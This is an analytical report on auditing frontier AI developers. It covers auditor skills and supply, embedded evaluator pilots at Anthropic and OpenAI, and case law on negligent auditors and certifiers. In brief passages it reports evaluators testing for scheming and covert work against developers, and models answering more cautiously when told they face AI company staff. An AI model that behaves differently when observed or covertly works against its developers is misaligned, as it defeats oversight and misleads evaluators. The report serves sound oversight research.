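An accounting firm that agreed to audit a frontier developer would still need people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Very few people probably have both assurance skills and knowledge of machine-learning safety, though nobody appears to have counted them. This shortage is less of a constraint because the members of an audit team can have different skills.

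### What the team has to know

The table lists the main skills for a governance audit. The last column is a rough judgement, in line with Homewood and colleagues' ratings of possible reviewers.

| Skill | Example of the work | Who mostly has it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing evidence and controls | Checking a sample of release approvals against emails and minutes | Accounting firms, certification bodies, internal auditors |
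| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Noticing that a biology test gave the model too few attempts | Specialist evaluators, government institutes, developers |
| Security | Finding out who could copy the model's weights | Cybersecurity firms, developers |
| Judging safety arguments | Deciding whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion | A few specialist evaluators, government institutes and academics, and developers |

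Evaluating dangerous capabilities requires several different skills. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. An organisation that is good at one of these may know little about the others.

A May review by METR (2026) shows why judging a safety argument takes more than careful checking. Anthropic had argued that its models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and had counted one missing response as a negative one, a mistake an accountant could have found by recounting. But an accountant would probably have needed a specialist to criticise the survey's size and framing, as METR did partly on the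 basis of its own earlier research into how badly calibrated the answers to such surveys are.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes a stricter view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. This seems too strict for checking whether a committee approved a release, but more reasonable for checking how the developer trained the model.

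The auditor also has to protect what it learns, and a small organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

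### Evidence of supply

The Financial Times' *Big Four post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* analysed more than 50,000 advertisements from January 2020 to January 2026 in six English-speaking countries. In 2025 almost 7% of the Big Four's advertisements required AI skills, up from less than 2% in 2022, while just under 3% were for auditors. Most of the jobs that called for experience of both AI and auditing were for people who build AI tools for auditors. PwC's global chair said in 2025 that the company could not find the "hundreds and hundreds" of AI engineers it wanted.

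These figures support the claim of a shortage only indirectly. The newspaper used a language model to classify the advertisements and checked 500 by hand, and one advertisement can cover several jobs. The newspaper left IT and cybersecurity auditors out of the audit category, although they are probably the auditors best placed to move into this work. An AI engineer who automates tax returns may also know nothing about AI safety.

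In 2024 the UK government's technology department estimated that 524 firms, with about 12,500 employees, were selling AI assurance in the UK, though only 84 of the firms specialised in it. A firm that checks recruitment software for bias counts towards the 524, but it may have nobody who can assess whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. In a 2025 roadmap the department planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future AI assurance profession.

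The developers' lists of outside evaluators are much shorter. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. In November 2026, OpenAI chose METR and Apollo Research again, along with Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. That makes seven private organisations, or eight with Hugging Face, though other evaluators exist. Most of those listed are known for testing or studying models rather than auditing companies. Government institutes also have relevant experts, but a developer can't normally hire an institute as its auditor.

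A small organisation can assess several developers if its assessments are not too detailed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The pilot also suggests that the supply of evaluators depends on access as well as staffing, because evaluators have little chance to learn how to examine a developer from the inside until a developer gives them access.

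### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

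Two days before the announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto but can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. Anthropic decides what falls into a category, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

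These terms clearly improve on those METR had for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic so far began before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast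 as before.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was broader than the one announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. When a committee of the British parliament later asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

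### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four organisations with different jobs:

- Apollo Research is to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and to judge whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is to search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
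- Transluce is to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire is to study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working for four months. Apollo Research may publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or it can establish the information independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can say so.

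Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and is unpaid. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can publish results only about released models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publication leaves a serious gap for the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release.

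OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

### Whether these arrangements are audits

Neither arrangement has yet produced an audit opinion on a developer's governance. The closest thing is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which an outsider reached a partly unfavourable conclusion about a developer's claim. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. However, METR reviewed one section of a risk report rather than compliance with the whole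 framework, and did not offer limited or reasonable assurance against suitable criteria.

Other METR work is further from an audit. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days of remote access, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's assessors are mostly examining models, tests and monitoring systems rather than governance.

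Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a good argument against auditors giving opinions on whether a model might escape human control, but it is weaker against compliance reviews, since some commitments in companies' frameworks are already clear enough to check.

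### An estimate of demand

The number of auditors needed depends on how many developers the law covers, how many people audit each one and how long each audit takes. The first three rows of the table are assumptions. The last two also depend on the assumption that a full-time auditor spends 40 weeks a year on audits.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | 10 | 15 |
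| People per audit | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Weeks per audit | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Person-weeks per audit | 24 | 80 | 192 |
| Full-time auditors for annual audits | 4 | 20 | 72 |
| Full-time auditors for six-monthly audits | 7 | 40 | 144 |

Six companies signed the White House accord, and twelve had frameworks in May 2025, so ten is a reasonable middle figure for the number of developers. METR's work on research acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered a single question. Apollo Research's pilot will take about 100 person-weeks if all six people work full time. A whole governance audit covers more than either project, but much of it is routine checking of records.

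The six-monthly row is double the annual one. That estimate may be too high, because the second audit of the year could reuse work from the first. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of review for very large developers. If it covered ten developers, six of them very large, the middle assumptions would give 20 full-time auditors for the annual audits and another 24 for the IVOs' six-monthly reports.

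Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the British AI assurance market, but the work needs particular people at particular times. The Illinois duty starts on the same day for every developer that already meets the definition, so several may want their audits at once. If all ten developers did, they would need 80 auditors rather than 20. If each team included a biology specialist, ten of them would have to be free in the same ten weeks, with no conflicts of interest. If conflicts ruled out half of the candidates for each audit, the pool would have to be about twice as large. Developers also want many of the same people to test their models.

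### Ways to stretch the supply

The joint teams that Homewood and colleagues suggested are the quickest remedy, and Brundage and colleagues also recommend subcontracting and consortia. Such teams make better use of existing specialists but do not add to their number. Three accounting firms could all name the same biologist in their bids, and a regulator that looked at each bid separately might count three biologists.

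Secondments could produce people who understand both auditing and AI testing. An accounting firm might send two of its controls auditors to METR for six months, and METR might send two researchers to the firm to learn how to document evidence and decide which lapses are material. However, METR would have two fewer researchers for its testing in the meantime.

Training takes longer. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) suggests that governments fund courses and that firms retrain existing auditors, but notes that both depend on standards for AI audits. Without standards, a course provider has to guess what to teach. A security auditor could perhaps learn to follow a capability test in a few months, but learning to design one would probably take much longer.

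AI can also do some of the work. METR used most of the free model access from Anthropic for data analysis, and an auditor could have a model read every release record instead of a sample. But using a developer's own model to look for problems at that developer is risky. Krywko reports that Transluce found models behaved slightly differently depending on who they were told they were talking to, and gave more cautious answers to AI company staff. A rival's model would avoid part of the problem, but the developer may refuse to send it confidential records. An auditor could instead run a model with downloadable weights on the developer's premises and check a sample of its work by hand. A person would still have to decide what the results meant and sign the report.

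Funding also limits supply. METR and Transluce accepted no fees for the work described here, which helps their independence but means someone else has to pay for more staff. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

### Hiring from the companies being audited

Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for developers, so an auditor that needs experts quickly will want to hire from the developers, which conflicts with the demand for independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those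 employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence that these ties do not stop it from publishing unfavourable findings. That criticism does not show what an auditor without such ties would have found. Embedding may also create new ties. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the set-up was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but it takes more people, and each new team has to learn how the company works.

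Brundage and colleagues' cooling-off periods would also shrink the pool of auditors for a time. How much depends on whether the rule covers only former employers or the whole industry. Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for an audit firm in January 2028 and sells any shares. Under a two-year rule limited to former employers, the researcher could audit Google immediately but not OpenAI until 2030. If the rule covered the whole industry, the researcher could not audit any developer until 2030, when much of their knowledge of frontier models would be out of date. The narrower rule seems better while specialists are so scarce, provided that audit reports disclose team members' former employers.

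## Court decisions on negligent auditors and certifiers

An auditor that misses a serious failing at a frontier developer could face claims from the developer, from investors and from people hurt by a model. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim yet. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November against five companies, all of them developers, that seeks to halt advanced AI development. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) reports that the nonprofits allege risks to public health and computer systems.

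The law on developers is itself unsettled. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that claimants increasingly rely on negligence because it is flexible and almost any court will hear it, and expects different jurisdictions to reach different results. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary tort law will largely govern frontier AI until legislators regulate it more. A court dealing with an AI auditor would therefore have to reason from older cases about accountants, surveyors and other certifiers. These cases show how judges have thought about comparable professional opinions, but not how a particular court would rule.

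### Claims by the client

The developer has the easiest claim to bring because it hired the auditor. Courts normally expect a professional to do the contracted work with reasonable care, even if the contract does not mention care. A client can usually sue for breach of contract, negligence or both, and the choice can affect the deadline for suing and the losses the client can recover. The contract may cap the auditor's liability, for example at the amount of the fee.

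If the client has failed, whoever takes over its affairs may sue instead. In May 2026 a federal judge in Vermont allowed the liquidator of an insolvent insurer to continue suing the insurer's auditor for negligence over three years of audited accounts, according to Mealey's *Auditor Denied Judgment In Suit Alleging Negligence In Audit Of Insurer* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the auditor had been negligent.

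A client's own conduct can defeat or reduce its claim against an auditor. In Kirschner v. KPMG (2010), New York's highest court treated managers' fraud as the company's own, with a narrow exception, and would not let those suing on the company's behalf shift the loss to its auditor. Under that rule, a developer whose executives hid a skipped test might recover nothing from an auditor that failed to notice the omission. In Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton (2021), the client had made a mistake but had not committed fraud. The UK Supreme Court let it recover losses caused by its auditor's negligent accounting advice, but halved the damages because the client was also at fault.

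### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited claims

Outsiders who lose money have a much harder time recovering it. The leading American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern, a rubber importer, that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million when the company was insolvent. An employee had added over $700,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors never checked the 17 supporting invoices, which lacked shipping and order numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate to make loans and lost money when Stern went bankrupt.

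In Ultramares v. Touche, the court held that a jury could find the audit negligent, but it set aside the verdict of about $188,000 because Touche owed Ultramares no duty of care. Touche had given its client Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet and knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares or any particular loan. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a duty to every reader would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

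Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The buyer could sue over the wrong weight because the certificate's whole purpose was to inform the buyer. The audit of Stern, by contrast, was mainly for Stern's benefit. Liability for an honest blunder was "bounded by the contract", according to the passage quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*.

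This protection did not extend to fraud, which for Cardozo included claiming knowledge one did not have. An AI auditor who writes "in our opinion, the developer complied" may just be mistaken. But if the auditor writes "we inspected the logs of all seven evaluations" without opening them, it has made a false statement of fact about its own work, and people outside the contract may be able to sue over it.

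New York has since relaxed its rule slightly. Under Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen (1985), an outsider can sue if the auditor knew the report was for a particular purpose, knew a particular party was meant to rely on it, and did something that linked it to that party, such as meeting a lender to discuss the audit. Lawyers call this near-privity (privity is the relationship between parties to a contract). Investors in several hedge funds recently won an arbitration on this basis against an auditor they had not hired. In January 2026 a New York trial court rejected a challenge to the arbitrators' findings, and the auditor gave notice of an appeal, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Court Rules for Investors in Lawsuit Over Negligent Private Fund Audits*.

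### Section 552 and Bily

Many other American courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts can choose whether to adopt it. Section 552 covers people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business. They are liable for financial loss only if two conditions hold:

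- the claimant belongs to a limited group whom the supplier means to guide, or knows that the client means to guide;
- the claimant justifiably relied on the information in a transaction that the supplier knew it was meant to influence, or in a substantially similar one.

The Restatement gives examples of the limits on an auditor's liability. If a client tells its auditor that it needs a report to borrow $50,000, the auditor may be liable to the lender even if nobody has named the lender. But an auditor who does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose is not liable to a bank that later relies on it, even though auditors know that banks regularly rely on such audits.

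The California Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), a dispute over the audit of Osborne Computer. Arthur Young gave the company's 1982 accounts a clean opinion and delivered 100 printed copies. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but the investors' expert said that Osborne had actually lost more than $3 million and that the audit had over 40 deficiencies. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and suggested a letter to the board about weak controls, but his superiors did not send one. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983, and a jury awarded investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

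The California Supreme Court reversed the award. Only a client can sue an auditor for general negligence, it held, though people whom the auditor meant to influence in a specific type of transaction can sue for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires them to have actually and justifiably relied on a false statement in the report. The court gave three reasons for its limit:

- The client controls its own records and the auditor only checks them, so liability to every foreseeable reader would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault.
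- Investors and lenders can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own audit or negotiating better terms.
- Wider liability might make audits more expensive and harder to get without making them better, especially in new industries where many companies fail.

The third reason would appeal to an AI auditor, whose clients are in a new industry with unusually large risks. But the court had no empirical data to support its prediction, and noted that the other side had none either.

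Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, pointed out that small investors can't afford their own audits and that the majority's rule rewards auditors for not asking who will read their reports. "An assurance with no legal recourse is essentially a hoax," she wrote. Her objection has some force for AI audits, because few readers could repeat the auditor's work. Even a large pension fund has no right to inspect a developer's test logs.

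### Caparo and the purpose of an audit

The leading British case is the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical goods, and then took it over. Caparo said it had relied on accounts, audited by Touche Ross, that showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had actually lost over £400,000. The House of Lords had to assume these allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether the auditor owed Caparo a duty of care.

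In Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords decided that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to Caparo, which had bought shares in the company in reliance on its audited accounts. The Lords reasoned that Parliament required company audits to help shareholders exercise their rights together at general meetings, for example by questioning the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Caparo therefore had no claim either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more.

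| Authority | Outsiders who can recover for a careless report | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramares, New York Court of Appeals | Almost none, though later cases allow claims by parties close to the auditor | Claims could be unlimited |
| Section 552 of the Restatement | A limited group that the report was meant to guide in a known type of transaction | The auditor should be able to judge its risk in advance |
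| Bily, California Supreme Court | Much the same group, if they relied on a false statement in the report | Liability should match fault, and investors can protect themselves |
| Caparo, House of Lords | Known recipients who relied on the report for the purpose it was made for | The purpose of the audit defines the duty |

A few American courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. In Bily, the California court counted three state high courts that had endorsed claims by people who foreseeably relied on an audit, and at least 17 decisions that favored the Restatement approach. New Jersey, one of the three, has since narrowed its rule by statute.

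An investor who read an audit report published under the Illinois law would probably lose under all four authorities in the table. Publication makes reliance foreseeable, but that is not enough. Caparo's reasoning would also count against the investor, because the Illinois audit exists to reduce catastrophic risk rather than to help people value shares. The investor might cite another part of section 552, which extends liability when someone has a public duty to provide information, but that part covers only the people and transactions the duty was meant to protect, and California adopted only the narrower rule.

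The position changes if the developer tells its auditor that the report will go to ten funds considering a $5 billion investment, because those funds look like a limited group in a known transaction. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to give investors more confidence. If an engagement letter stated this aim for a particular share sale, the investors' claim would be stronger.

Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933, buyers of newly registered shares can also sue an accountant, or anyone else "whose profession gives authority" to a statement, who agreed to be named as having certified part of the registration statement. The defendant escapes liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Whether AI auditing is such a profession is unsettled, so a cautious auditor would refuse to let a developer use its safety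 opinion in a share offering.

### The Illinois statute for accountants

Under section 30.1 of the Illinois Public Accounting Act, a licensed accountant is generally not liable to people outside the contract for its professional services. The first exception is for fraud and intentional misrepresentation. The second applies if the accountant knew that a primary intent of the client was for the work to benefit or influence the person suing. The accountant can narrow the second exception by naming the intended users in writing to the client and sending those users a copy.

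The statute protects people and firms "licensed or authorized to practice under this Act", and their employees, partners, members, officers and shareholders. It would probably not protect a specialist evaluator with no accountancy licence. Nor would it probably protect an evaluator working as an accounting firm's subcontractor, unless a court read "employees" to include subcontractors. The state's AI audit law does not extend the protection to either. An accounting firm and an unlicensed evaluator could therefore sign the same opinion on the same developer and face different claims.

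The statute might make little difference to investors' claims, because Illinois courts already restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, with an exception for claims against businesses that supply information to guide others' transactions. It could matter much more for injury claims. It refers to "civil damages", not just financial loss, so a licensed firm could argue that it also blocks claims by people hurt by a model. A court might reply that the legislature was thinking of lenders and investors. The firm would also have to show that an AI safety audit is one of the professional services the statute covers.

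### Why physical injury is different

Courts are more willing to recognise a duty when carelessness causes physical harm than when it causes only financial loss. The California court in Bily gave the example of a driver who causes a crash that blocks a bridge. The driver must pay the people injured, but probably not everyone who loses business because the bridge is closed. A court opinion reproduced in *B. Economic Harm* makes the same distinction for professionals, applying traditional tort principles to personal injuries but not to financial losses.

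Bily and Caparo therefore do not settle a claim by someone injured with a model's help. The person may never have heard of the audit, so a claim that depends on having read the report would fail. The best-known alternative is negligent undertaking, in section 324A of the Restatement. It applies to someone who agrees to provide a service to another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If that person does it carelessly and physical harm results, an injured third party can sue in any of three situations:

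- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken on a duty that the client owed to the third party;
- the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

An auditor can contest all three. Failing to notice a danger usually does not increase the risk, and an auditor normally checks the developer's work without taking over the developer's duty to the public. Reliance may be the injured person's best argument, because it is enough that the developer relied on the audit, even if the injured person did not. The argument is fairly strong if the developer cancelled an internal review because an outside auditor was coming, and that review would have found the problem.

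In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), several school districts had recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. A later employer hired him, and a student alleged that he assaulted her. The California Supreme Court allowed her claim against the districts to proceed even though she had never seen the recommendation letters, because the new employer had relied on them and the risk to students was foreseeable. Someone harmed by a dangerous AI model could make a similar argument if a misleading audit report had persuaded the developer's board to keep the model available. But the decision concerned misleading positive recommendations and did not create a general duty to discover danger.

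### Cases against certifiers

Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks (1996) is the most helpful American case for an injured person suing a certifier. William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association, a private body that set standards for blood banks and inspected them, had not recommended a test that would have screened out some infected donors. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed Snyder a duty of care and upheld a verdict that found it 30% responsible. The court stressed that blood banks and governments relied heavily on the association's standards.

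An AI auditor would point out that the blood banks association wrote the rules, while the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own rules. The comparison would be closer for a body that both wrote the evaluation standards and accredited the auditors. Courts also disagree about whether the association owed a duty to people infected through transfusions. In N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks (1999), a California appeal court held that the association owed no duty to a child infected in much the same way.

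The House of Lords ruled for the certifier in Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine (1995), known as The Nicholas H after the ship. The ship developed cracks in its hull while carrying metals across the Atlantic. A surveyor from a classification society, which certifies whether ships are seaworthy, first called for permanent repairs in dry dock, then changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later with cargo worth around $6 million.

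The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless but decided by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. They reasoned that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and that a new duty would add another layer of insurance. They also worried that a non-profit body working for safety at sea might start putting its own protection from lawsuits first. A nonprofit AI evaluator could make a similar argument. However, no comparable international rules divide the risk between AI developers and the public, and the claim was for lost cargo rather than for deaths.

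The Court of Appeal relied on that last distinction in Perrett v Collins (1998). An inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The court held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, because the certificate was meant to protect people in the aircraft and the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without it. An AI auditor whose approval is a legal condition of releasing a model would be in a position much like the inspector's. The comparison is weaker for the Illinois audit, which is annual and does not control releases.

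An auditor's liability also depends on what it agreed to examine. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, victims sued Bureau Veritas, which had audited working conditions for a clothing retailer. Ontario's courts dismissed the claim in Das v. George Weston, largely because Bureau Veritas had not agreed to inspect the building's structure. An AI auditor hired only to check whether tests took place would similarly argue that it never agreed to assess whether the model was safe.

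### Breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

European courts have examined a certifier's role most closely in the litigation over breast implants that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had secretly filled with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system as a notified body, the kind of assessor that the AI Act uses for some high-risk systems. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) recounts how courts in two countries reached opposite results about the same work.

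A German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland should have made unannounced visits and checked PIP's invoices, and that doing so would have exposed the silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, or to examine individual implants, but that they must act if they see evidence that a device may break the rules. The court said that the assessments were meant to protect patients, but that whether patients could get compensation depended on national law.

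Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations and could rely on PIP's documents. In France, a Toulon court found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest court set that decision aside in 2018. A Paris appeal court then found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. According to Langenbucher, the French rulings made compensation possible for thousands of victims. The German court later accepted that injured people may sometimes be able to sue a notified body in tort.

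A similar dispute could arise in a frontier audit if the auditor accepted a developer's spreadsheet of completed tests without asking for the original logs. If the auditor's standards did not require the logs, one court might excuse it while another might find it careless. EU law has since made unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers compulsory, so an assessor that skips them now is in a weaker legal position than TÜV Rheinland was.

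Langenbucher notes that the recent reform of EU product liability law covers software but still does not treat certifiers as manufacturers, and that the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI. Victims must therefore rely mostly on national negligence law.

The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD (a different company from TÜV Rheinland) declared a dam near the town of Brumadinho stable in 2018. The dam, which held waste from an iron mine owned by Vale, collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors charged employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020. They allege that TÜV SÜD's engineers knew the dam did not meet the usual safety margin and signed the declaration anyway to keep Vale's business. Relatives of victims and the municipality also sued the German parent company in Munich. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility, and neither set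 of proceedings appears to have produced a final ruling on its liability.

If the prosecutors are right, the engineers did something worse than make a mistake, and the case would have little bearing on honest auditors. It does show that claimants may pursue a certifier's parent company in another country. A large accounting firm thinking about auditing AI developers might well consider that risk.

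### A worked claim

Suppose a developer releases a model in April 2028 after running only five of the seven evaluations its framework requires before release. Both missing evaluations concern biological weapons. In February 2029 an auditor without an accountancy licence signs a report under the Illinois law, stating that the developer substantially complied in 2028. The audit team had counted the two missing evaluations as complete, although the logs listed them as cancelled. In September 2029 a user makes a toxin with the model's help and kills 12 people. An investor who bought $50 million of the developer's shares in March loses $20 million when the price falls.

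**Breach** is the easiest element to prove, and it is much the same for all three claimants. The framework listed seven evaluations, and the logs showed only five. The expert in Bily could measure the auditor's work against detailed professional standards. AI auditors mostly lack such standards, but a claimant can show that two evaluations were missing without them. Carelessness would be much harder to prove if the developer had run all seven evaluations and the auditor had failed to notice that two were badly designed.

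**The developer** has a contract with the auditor, so the auditor clearly owed it a duty. Causation is harder to prove, because the developer's own staff knew that they had skipped the evaluations. The developer could answer that its board did not know and would have ordered them in February. It would also have to show that the evaluations would probably have revealed the danger and led to safeguards that stopped the user. If senior executives had deliberately misled the auditor, a court following Kirschner might reject the whole claim. The damages might include the wasted fee and part of what the developer paid to victims' families, but the contract's cap might limit the total to $2 million.

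**The investor** would probably fail to establish that the auditor owed it a duty, because the auditor wrote the report for legal compliance and knew nothing about the share purchase. Even if the auditor had known that the report was for a group of buyers that included this investor, the investor would still have to prove that it relied on the report and would not have bought the shares otherwise. The auditor would look for other reasons for the purchase, such as the developer's fast-growing sales, as the California court did in Bily. The damages might also be less than $20 million. If the shares would have been worth $45 million in March had the skipped evaluations been public, the investor overpaid by $5 million. It would have to persuade the court that its reliance on the report also caused the rest of the loss.

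The victims' families have the most sympathetic claim, but also the least predictable. They would probably rely on section 324A, arguing that an audit of catastrophic-risk controls is plainly meant to protect the public and that the board relied on it. The auditor would reply that it agreed to review compliance, not to keep the public safe. The families could cite Snyder and the auditor could cite N.N.V., but an Illinois court would not have to follow either.

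The families would then face the same causation problem as the developer. The model had been available for ten months before the report, so a better audit could only have prevented harm after February 2029. If the attack had happened in January, the claim would fail however careless the auditor had been. For the September attack, the auditor would argue that the user could have turned to another model. It would also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation, but this argument is weaker because the skipped evaluations were meant to detect this kind of misuse.

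If the families won, they could claim for losses such as the victims' financial support and companionship. In Illinois, a defendant less than 25% at fault generally pays only its own share of damages other than medical expenses. If those damages were $60 million and the jury found the auditor 10% at fault, the auditor would owe $6 million unless a statute made it immune. That sum is small for a Big Four firm but could bankrupt a nonprofit with fifteen staff if insurance didn't cover it.

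## Statutory immunity, penalties and the theory of auditor liability

The courts have left auditors' liability uncertain. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would license IVOs, would settle it largely in the auditors' favour. If a licensed IVO carelessly approved a developer's safeguards and a catastrophe followed, it would owe the victims nothing. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the threat of a lawsuit would have kept IVOs careful and on what other incentives they would have to take care.

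### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make an IVO immune from all federal and state claims for loss arising from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed, provided it held a licence at the time. The immunity would cover claims by the IVO's own client as well as by third parties, so a developer that had compensated victims could not recover any of that money from the IVO.

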